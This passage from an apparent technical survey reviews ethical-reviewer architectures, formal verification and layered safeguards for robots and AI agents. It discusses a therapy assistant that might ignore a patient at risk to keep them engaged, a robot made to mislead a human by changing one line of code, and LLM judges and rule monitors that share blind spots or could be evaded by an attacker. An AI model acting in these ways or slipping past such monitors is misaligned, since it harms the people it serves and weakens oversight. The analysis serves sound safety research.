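- Privacy: if information is sensitive, protect it.
- Wishes: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The rule about wishes has priority, so a patient can ask the assistant to share something private.

A patient then writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals the patient's location, so the privacy rule applies. The patient has not expressed a wish and no rule mentions danger, so Φ contains only "protect the location". The assistant can't send help without revealing where the patient is, so the DMM proposes to do nothing. The Guard confirms that doing nothing discloses no data and allows it.

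All three modules have worked as designed, yet a patient at risk has received no reply. The privacy rule allowed the assistant to keep talking to the patient, but no rule required it to.

A human overseer, whom Jahn and colleagues call the Moral Advisor, now corrects the assistant. The correction has three parts: what the assistant did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk) and why (the harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module checks whether reporting was among the permitted types. It wasn't, so the fault lay in the rules and not in the DMM or the Guard. The module adds a third rule:

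- Risk: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

It also gives this rule priority over every rule that applied in the criticized case, here the privacy rule. If the same message arrives again, the assistant must report it.

The adviser needs no programming skills, and the new rule covers similar cases as well as this one. But the correction comes after the mistake, so the first failure harms someone unless the adviser finds it in testing. The new rule also puts reporting above privacy for every foreseeable harm, from a skipped meal to suicide, until another correction narrows it.

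When the DMM later proposes to phone for help, the Guard checks the number and may reject the call if the number isn't an emergency line.

The Guard's test, at least as Jahn and colleagues define it, has a weakness because an action needs to fit only one permitted type to pass. Suppose a patient mentions their address and asks not to discuss their family. Φ then contains "protect the address" and "avoid the family". A message that avoids the family but gives the address to a stranger fits the second type, so it would pass. An earlier version of the design, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), would block that message because it required an action to fit every obligation in a consistent set.

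### When the rules leave a conflict open

In the paper's fourth case, the patient announces the same plan but asks for no intervention. All three rules now apply. The risk rule defeats the privacy rule, as before, but it also conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has set a priority between the two. Φ therefore contains both "report the risk" and "follow the wish not to intervene", and the DMM chooses between them.

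Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in this because the DMM can estimate how likely the patient is to act and whether an intervention would work, which the Moral Module's rules can't do. In their example, the DMM decides to report because reporting best fits its goal of providing good therapy.

The result depends on the goal. If a company had trained the assistant to keep patients using the service, the DMM might respect the wish because calling an ambulance would end the conversation. The Guard would approve, since the rules permit both options. The record would show that both were allowed, but not why the assistant chose this one. GRACE thus keeps morality separate from goals only where someone has already settled the moral question, and otherwise falls back on a single opaque policy.

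Missing priorities between rules will be common at first. The therapy assistant's three rules form three pairs, and two of those pairs have priorities. A system with twenty rules would have 190 pairs. Many of those will never conflict, but the adviser supplies the missing priorities one incident at a time.

Baum and colleagues settled open conflicts by chance, which at least keeps the agent's goals out of the decision. However, their algorithm draws again at every step, which favours whichever option can't be undone. Suppose a robot must either wait, because a person is blocking a narrow bridge, or push past to save someone who is drowning. If it draws "wait", it draws again a moment later. With equal odds on each draw, the probability that it is still waiting after three draws is only 1 in 8.

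A better arrangement would combine GRACE with the 2018 arbiter so that the goal-seeking module never decides a moral question. The DMM, or a separate evidential reasoner, could estimate the risk and pass the estimate to the Moral Module, which would make the decision. The people responsible for the norms could choose a fallback in advance for conflicts that remain unresolved, such as alerting a human clinician when a patient threatens self-harm.

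### A delivery robot on a narrow bridge

Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), tests an architecture closely related to GRACE. Dargasz trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. All the results come from a simulated grid, where the agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The agent might push people into the water as it crosses, and other people sometimes fall in.

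The agent has a reason theory and three neural networks. One network delivers packages, another takes control when the theory requires a rescue, and the third estimates the risk of pushing someone. A shield blocks any move whose estimated risk exceeds 0.8. A simulated moral judge, a program with fixed rules, taught the agent that it should rescue people, that it should not push them, and that rescue has priority.

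Dargasz compared this modular agent with one that had a single policy. An established method calculated how heavily the rewards had to weigh moral outcomes for the best policy to put them first. Each agent then ran 1,000 test episodes:

| | Modular agent | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
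| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued anyone in the water. The modular agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in. It pushed people only in the 44 episodes where its two duties conflicted, as its priorities required. The single policy had learned that it could wait briefly for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people tended to fall in, and waited there.

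The flattened design had better outcomes. The modular agent's advantage is that its 44 pushes result from one line in its priorities, which anyone can find and change.

Dargasz tested both types of agent on another map and then moved the place where people fell in. The modular agent carried out rescues in only 99 of 396 episodes, and the single policy in 61 of 791. This supports the claim that a single policy is brittle, since its skill depended on details of one map, but the modular agent failed badly too. Its reason theory still required a rescue, but its rescue network steered it to the old spot. The modular agent was easier to repair, because Dargasz retrained only its rescue network, whereas the single-policy agent needed new reward weights and a new policy.

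The modules were also less independent than they appear in the diagram. In one test, a motionless person blocked one of the map's two bridges. A delivery network trained without the shield kept trying to use that bridge, the shield kept stopping it, and it delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the shield on, it delivered every package. When Dargasz moved the person to the other bridge, the risk network failed to recognize the danger, and the agent pushed the person off 438 times without detecting any moral conflict. Retraining the risk network stopped the pushing, but the agent reached its destination in only 586 episodes until the delivery network was retrained too. The goal-seeking part still has to be trained to work within the moral limits, even when they are separate from it.

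Fixed priorities caused a different problem when outcomes depended on chance. Dargasz started the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge and a 10% chance per step that the swimmer would drown. The agent pushed someone in 456 runs and completed the rescue in 761. When the chance of drowning was 30% per step, it pushed someone in 450 runs and completed the rescue in 413. Dargasz defends the priority as sound for a judge who doesn't know these probabilities, but concedes that the second result may provoke more resentment. A judge who knew them might well reverse the priority. Horty's framework allows priorities that depend on circumstances, but the thesis uses fixed ones.

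Putting morality before the task could also be too rigid. In another test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route, but it took the shortest route because the rescue network does not take packages into account.

The agent and the judge also applied the same duty differently. The judge required the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the risk network had learned only to avoid collisions. The agent therefore walked onto occupied bridges, and the judge flagged this as a violation. That feedback went to the reason theory, which already contained the correct rule.

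### A classifier for a robot arm

Writing reasons and priorities by hand, or learning them one correction at a time, is slow. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, take a quicker route for a robot arm. The input is a written description of the task. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further on a public collection of everyday moral judgements, estimates the probability p that the task is unacceptable. The governor then computes a risk score:

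R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V.

Here m is the higher of the model's two label probabilities, and V is their variance. The arm carries out the task if R is below a set threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose.

The last two terms are meant to account for uncertainty, but they largely cancel because the term with m is largest when the model is undecided and the term with V is largest when it is certain. Together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1, so the risk score is little more than p on a different scale. A confident mistake therefore scores almost the same as a confident correct answer.

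In validation, the classifier was 73% accurate. It missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable task descriptions (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative filter, but a conservative filter should miss less than it wrongly flags. During training, the error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, while the error on the training examples fell below 0.05. As they acknowledge, the model was memorizing its examples rather than learning to generalize.

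The tests of the arm used only simulated task descriptions, so they provide no evidence about a physical robot. The governor also scores only the description, not the scene, so "Hand over the knife" gets the same score whether the person is reaching for the handle or looking the other way. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut plan to add cameras and sensors that detect how close people are. The governor would then need an evidential reasoner like the one Dennis and Fisher proposed, and its verdicts would depend on how well that reasoner recognizes what is happening.

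## What can be proved about an ethical reviewer, and what does separating it not solve?

If an ethical reviewer has explicit rules, engineers can prove things about how it applies them, whereas they can only measure how often a classifier errs. These proofs don't establish that the reviewer's rules are right or that its information is accurate.

### Checking the consequence engine

Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and picks the least harmful, began as a Python program in which a single formula combined the ethical scores with ordinary navigation. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield separated the two. Their engine receives the available actions and keeps only the ethically best, still putting humans before robots. Another routine then picks the remaining action that takes the robot closest to its goal.

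They rewrote the engine in Java because their model checker works on actual Java programs rather than on simplified descriptions. The world around the program still had to be simple, since this kind of model checker needs a finite number of states. They made the arena a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

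The model checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. The team therefore proved a weaker property for each of the two humans: if the human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, they do not fall in.

A second model checker, which calculates probabilities, then showed that human 1 never falls into the hole and human 2 falls in 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move takes it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to human 2. This result is consistent with the proof, because the proved property guarantees nothing when there is no safe path.

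Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the engine judges one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad moves later. In a Simplex design, the recoverable set prevents the equivalent mistake for physical safety. An ethical counterpart would reject any move after which the robot could no longer reach a person at risk.

The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls or the robot collides. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four. The engine selected an action that it predicted would send a human into the hole only when every other action would do the same. With Winfield's original scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision, this is because an action that makes the human fall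 scores at least 10 for the human, while one that doesn't scores at most 4.

### An aircraft that follows its ranking

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved a similar property for an uncrewed aircraft. They proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", where a belief is a statement stored in the program, such as "the brakes have failed".

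An earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), describes how an autonomous aircraft chooses between plans that might raise ethical concerns. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no such plan applies, or those it has tried have failed, it requests new ones from a route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank based on how serious a violation would be. The aircraft picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious, and if two plans tie, it compares their next worst violations.

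In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Left off the runway | Damage to itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Right off the runway | Damage to itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Straight on | A crewed aircraft crossing ahead (4) |

The aircraft turns left because the worst violation on that route has rank 2. In another scenario, an oncoming aircraft copies the first aircraft's evasive turns. The team let each plan succeed or fail at any point and proved that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

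The proof takes the ranking as given, and the program listing in the 2013 paper accidentally shows why that is dangerous. For the runway scenario, the listing gives the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. This is presumably a misprint, since the team's aircraft did turn left. An aircraft that ran the listing as printed would follow its ranking perfectly and carry straight on into the crewed aircraft.

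Even a ranking in the intended order is crude, because Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. Their general order puts people above animals, the aircraft and other property. A slight risk of bruising one person therefore counts as worse than the near-certain destruction of a power line that supplies a hospital.

### The house that would not evacuate

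Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proving that a system applies its rules correctly from checking that it has the right rules. To check the rules themselves, they use scenarios with an agreed answer. In an emergency landing, the aircraft should use a public road only if no empty field is available, and a model checker confirmed that the rules produce this choice for every combination of four landing sites. A similar check on the runway scenario would catch the reversed ranks.

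Dennis and Fisher dispute some designers' view that such checks are unnecessary if the people affected can read and approve the rules. Their counterexample is a smart home that applies the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one.

Suppose a fire starts at night in a house that can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Having the lights on counts as −1 because it uses energy, and people being safe counts as +10, so doing both yields +9. But people need the lights to see their way out. A bad consequence is therefore the means to a good one, so the principle forbids the plan and the house doesn't evacuate anyone.

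Each line of the model looks reasonable, and its developers didn't foresee the result. At first they couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the energy use as bad, rather than the lights being on, because using energy isn't what lets people see. This would also fix a problem they don't mention. The principle forbids intending a bad consequence, but in their published version the house intends the lights to be on, which the model counts as bad.

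### Different evidence for different layers

Proofs like these cover only part of what a regulator needs before allowing a system into service. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into three layers and review which methods suit each:

| Layer | What it handles | Aviation example | Formal evidence |
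|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Theorem proving, for instance of control stability; model checking mostly of coarse abstractions |
| Rules | Required behaviour in normal operation | Rules of the Air | Model checking and theorem proving, both in wide use |
| Principles | Situations that no rule anticipates, or in which a rule should give way | Airmanship | Model checking of explicit decision-making; theorem proving is rarer |

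In the inspection robot, the reactions layer handles braking, the rules layer contains the ban on cameras in changing rooms, and the principles layer determines whether to enter a forbidden aisle to reach an injured worker.

Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what to verify from the licences that people need for the same job. A drone pilot, for example, should understand that if a crash is unavoidable, it is better to cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area, and tell air traffic control, than to respect the boundary and crash among people. If the software has an explicit component for such decisions, engineers can verify its priorities. Otherwise they can only test the software in scenarios.

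Licensing exams leave out abilities that examiners take for granted. For example, pilots' exams don't test whether a candidate would notice a wing coming off, but software needs an explicit requirement to treat that as a fault. Fisher and colleagues also describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out", because its results are only as accurate as the model and the requirement.

### Facts, actions and norms

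A proof about an ethical reviewer takes the facts stored in the reviewer as premises. If a hole is missing from the consequence engine's simulator, the robot may let someone walk into the hole without contradicting any theorem.

The best reply is that engineers can test the sensors separately and trace an error to its source, as with Dennis and Fisher's arbiter. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong limit stored with one that speeds to avoid a collision. The two cars may drive identically, but their stored beliefs differ. This reply works well for facts such as whether a room is occupied, but less well for whether someone would feel humiliated, because engineers have no reliable answer to test the sensor against.

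GRACE's Guard must also determine whether a concrete action matches an abstract permission such as "report the risk". Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. A permitted type of action describes a whole course of events, but the Guard has to judge the first step. If GRACE's therapy assistant dials an emergency number, it has begun a report, but it has reported nothing if nobody answers.

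The uncrewed aircraft has the same problem, since moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when it is on the ground but is harmless in the air. In the 2013 prototype, the programmers wrote the planner's ethical labels by hand for each scenario, so the proof did not cover this difficult step.

In a narrow domain, designers may be able to define each type of action in temporal logic and generate a monitor from the definition, as they do for safety shields. Where they can't, Jahn and colleagues suggest that the agent estimate the probability that an action will turn out to be of a permitted type. That is sensible, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate whose accuracy someone has to measure.

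Someone must also choose the norms. GRACE leaves this to its Moral Advisor, which could be a user, an expert committee or a publicly debated constitution. These might well support different norms. The law can also conflict with a ranking of norms. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law in 2020 didn't let drivers break the speed limit even to save a life, so a car that always put life first would sometimes break the law by design.

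No architecture can avoid this choice, since a single learned policy also favours some outcomes over others. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan and Michael Anderson would limit the problem by letting machines act alone only in domains where there is a consensus on the right behaviour. That might permit a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, but it would probably rule out Arkin's armed drone.

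### Changing one line

An explicit ethical component also gives anyone who wants to misuse a robot an obvious part to tamper with. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little an attacker would have to change. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was which, and the other was her assistant, which did know.

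About once a second, the assistant predicts where the human is heading and compares five actions. It can do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button, and it assumes that the human will go wherever it points. It gives each predicted outcome a score for the human, based on how far she ends up from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 on the button and almost 1 a metre away. It calculates a score for itself in the same way. One line of code determines which score the assistant maximizes, and the three experiments differed only in that line:

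| Version | What it maximizes | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the right button if she headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the rewarded button whatever she did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if she headed for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive version gains nothing from the human's loss. It uses the same predictions as the ethical version, because a robot that can work out how to protect someone also has what it needs to work out how to harm them. The published traces show only three repetitions of each case, but that is enough to show the change is possible.

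Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical defence in which the robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They doubt that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse, that regulation and legislation are needed, and that responsibility always rests with people.

In his contribution to the 2019 responses, Winfield calls those few lines of code a "single point of vulnerability". The best reply is that a single point is also easier to guard. A partition can stop other software from writing to the ethical reviewer, and running the model checker again would expose the minus sign, because the altered robot would choose harmful actions when harmless ones were available. Mixing the rules into a learned policy wouldn't remove the danger, since the robot could still predict people's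 behaviour. These defences work against accidents and many outside attackers, but not against a manufacturer who controls both the partition and the model checker, so Vanderelst and Winfield are right that this case needs law.

### Should machines hold explicit moral rules at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, recommend that designers leave explicit moral reasoning out of machines altogether. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason about moral questions without direct input from a person, and find none sufficient.

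Preventing harm does not by itself require giving a machine moral reasoning. A lawnmower, for example, has a guard over its blades. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that even if robots will inevitably work where lives are at stake, they can do so without a moral role. For example, Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the operator. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it operates.

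Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that a machine can recognize misuse. Suppose a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. The rule is generally good, but here it prevents her from escaping. They want designers to aim for "safe robots" and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

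The eight contributors to the 2019 responses agree on little except that research on such machines is valuable. Winfield concedes that explicitly ethical machines are not inevitable and doubts that using them in the real world is wise. He considers a moratorium premature because, in 2019, commercial development hadn't started. Adam Poulsen would not put moral reasoning in a breathalyser, and where a robot has it, he would let built-in safety features override it. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before a collision.

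Fabio Fossa gives the most convincing reason not to reduce ethics to safety. In his example, a patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, but her care robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. No safety feature would detect a problem, yet the robot is arguably doing something wrong.

Some of the dispute is about the word "moral". Engineers can check an ethical reviewer's rules whether or not the reviewer is a moral agent. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that machines can't be moral agents because they can't act for the right reasons, and it may be right.

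Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would build the reactions and rules layers and leave most of the principles layer to people. This suits the inspection robot, which can usually stop and call an operator, but not the aircraft whose brakes have failed, because nobody has time to answer. The aircraft's designers have to decide in advance which way it will turn, and if they write the decision as a ranking, other people can at least find the mistakes in it.

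## When do guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

Suppose engineers have proved that the inspection robot's monitor brakes in time, that the kernel gives the monitor its processor slot, and that the ethical reviewer follows its rules. Each proof makes assumptions about the rest of the robot or its surroundings. The proofs together don't show that the robot is safe unless all of these assumptions hold.

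### Matching assumptions to guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine such proofs. Engineers write a statement about each component in the form

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩.

According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), this means that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. The simplest rule then combines two components:

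If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means the component needs no assumption, and ∥ means two components run together. In the robot, M₁ could be the monitor with its brakes, and P could be the property that the robot stops before it hits a stationary obstacle. A would then be the assumption that the monitor gets the processor from 75 to 85 ms after every scan. M₂ would be the kernel, which provides that slot whatever the other programs do.

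*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for communicating programs by contradiction. If the combined system could hit an obstacle in some run, the kernel would still satisfy A in that run, because it does so in every run. The monitor would then have failed while A held, which the proof about the monitor has ruled out.

The monitor's proof has other assumptions, and something has to discharge each one, which means showing that it holds:

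| Assumption | What discharges it |
|---|---|
| The monitor runs after every scan | The kernel's timetable |
| No command bypasses the monitor | Inspection of every route to the motors |
| The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | The adaptation manager's estimate of wear |
| The LiDAR detects every obstacle at 1.8 m | Sensor tests, which give a measured rate |
| Obstacles stay still | Nothing in the robot, only a site rule that keeps people out |

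The combined guarantee is no stronger than the weakest entry in the right-hand column.

Two changes can also be safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the robot's engineers approve two changes. The first saves power by allowing the LiDAR to scan every 200 ms instead of every 100 ms, which raises the total delay from 0.4 s to 0.5 s. At 1.2 m/s, the robot then stops in 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32 m. The second saves time by allowing the robot to travel at 1.5 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s. With the normal delay, it then stops in 0.6 + 1.125 = 1.725 m. Both distances are within the LiDAR's 1.8 m range. With both changes, the robot needs 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 m to stop, which exceeds that range.

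Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe the same problem in mobile networks, where one controller may raise throughput while another saves energy by removing the capacity that the extra traffic needs. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking them again when conditions change. This check would catch the robot's problem, because the approval for slower scanning would include the assumption "speed at most 1.2 m/s". They present an initial architecture and formal model but no experiments yet.

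### Circular assumptions

The simple rule works when dependence runs in only one direction, as it does here because the kernel's guarantee does not depend on the monitor. When the guarantees of two components depend on each other, an invalid proof can look sound.

Suppose the navigator and the monitor each store the robot's speed limit, and each regularly copies the other's value so that either can recover after a restart. Engineers prove two statements:

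- If the monitor's limit is at most 1.5 m/s, so is the navigator's.
- If the navigator's limit is at most 1.5 m/s, so is the monitor's.

Both statements are true, but they don't guarantee that both limits are at most 1.5 m/s. Suppose a technician sets both to 2 m/s during maintenance and forgets to change them back. Each component then keeps copying 2 m/s from the other. Neither statement is false, because an "if" statement can be false only when its condition holds. At 2 m/s the robot needs 2.8 m to stop, so if the LiDAR first detects a drum at 1.8 m, the robot hits it at about 1.4 m/s.

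The engineers can fix the circular argument by proving that both limits are at most 1.5 m/s at start-up, and that if both are at most 1.5 m/s at one update, both still are at the next. Each step then relies only on an earlier one. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses time in this way to verify network routing. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) also uses induction to resolve a circular dependence between components, and its proof needs a starting case. In the robot, the starting case exposes the mistake, because nobody had checked the limits at start-up.

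Induction over time works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because any violation has a first moment. It doesn't work directly for guarantees that something good eventually happens. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle wide enough for only one, and each will eventually back out if the other eventually backs out. Both statements hold if the robots wait forever. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) discusses proof methods that prevent this kind of circularity. A simple solution is to impose an order, for example by making the robot with the lower serial number back out unconditionally.

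The theorem about the Safe-ROS safety program is of this "eventually" kind. An engineer who wanted to combine it with a theorem about the navigator would have to check that neither component waits for the other.

### When misses share a cause

Some entries in the table of assumptions are measured rates. Designers often hope that when they combine several imperfect checks, each will catch what the others miss. If two checks each miss 1 dangerous case in 100 and their misses are independent, 1 dangerous case in 10,000 will get past both.

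Reliability engineers describe departures from independence with the beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that defeats the other components too. If each check misses a proportion p of cases, the proportion that both miss is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. A tenth of the misses sharing a cause has made the pair about eleven times worse than the multiplication suggested. Further checks barely help if the shared cause defeats them as well:

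| Number of checks | Misses if independent | Misses if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The right-hand column can never fall below 1 in 1,000, which is βp. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered safeguards around generative AI, proves a general version of this limit. A designer with two checks would therefore do better to remove shared causes than to add a third check. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the figure for two checks to about 1 in 5,050.

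Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because redundant parts look independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, warns against judging protection by the number of barriers, and adds that even different kinds of barrier may not be independent. Two LiDARs on the inspection robot would both miss a glass door. A LiDAR and a camera might not both miss it, but both would stop working if they shared a power supply and it failed.

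Testing can't show that components fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If two components each fail once in 100,000 trials and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion trials on average. At one trial a second, engineers would wait an average of more than 300 years to see a joint failure. Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough to treat it as an axiom.

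### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Experiments are possible at lower levels of reliability. The best-known experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system uses the answer that the majority of versions give.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

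Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students measured the angle at one of the points but checked only for 0° or only for 180°, when either angle indicates a line. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, as every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

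Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that other applications might behave differently. Their result meant that voting may deliver less reliability than theory predicts, but not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

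Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A typical mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is different when the points form an obtuse triangle.

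Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for over half of all the failures. But the worst group failed 419 times, because a majority of its members shared a mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model had written all five.

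### Do AI models miss the same things?

Many agent systems use one language model to check another, but this works less well when both make the same mistakes, as they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies, so pairs of more accurate models may not be better at catching each other's errors.

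Adding more models has little effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and many items were ones on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel was still no substitute for nine separate opinions.

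A natural remedy is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on claims that two models judge true or false. If the models wrongly accept proportions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one version of the test, which inferred each model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when their judgements were inferred another way. The models were wrong so often that many of their errors overlapped by chance alone.

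The formula suggests that diversity would help more when both checks are accurate. If each missed 1 case in 100, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from about 1 in 273 cases to 1 in 374. This assumes the correlations stay the same when errors are rare, which these experiments don't show.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that answers yes to both questions has contradicted itself, and if both models do this, they share an error. The method can't detect errors when the models are consistently wrong, as they would be if they shared a confident misconception.

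Combining a language-model judge with text-matching rules gave the most encouraging result. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks missed the same dangerous actions by software agents, such as deleting a database. Of 560 such actions, a set of 174 rules missed 13.4% and the judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. With two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

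How well a check performed alone was a poor guide to how much it added. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth, but the judges already caught nearly all of those actions, so the pack closed no gap in any combination of three judges. Yang's figures did not test the checks against anyone trying to get past them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches. The results were also weaker on one set of actions outside the rules' intended domain, where the rules missed 52.9% and the advantage of combining them with a judge was much less clear.

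### May a monitor use the system it guards?

Designers usually avoid shared causes of failure by forbidding a monitor to use anything from the learned system it guards, which leaves the monitor with less information. A car's safety system might detect a parked van but fail to identify which lane it is in, and brake unnecessarily.

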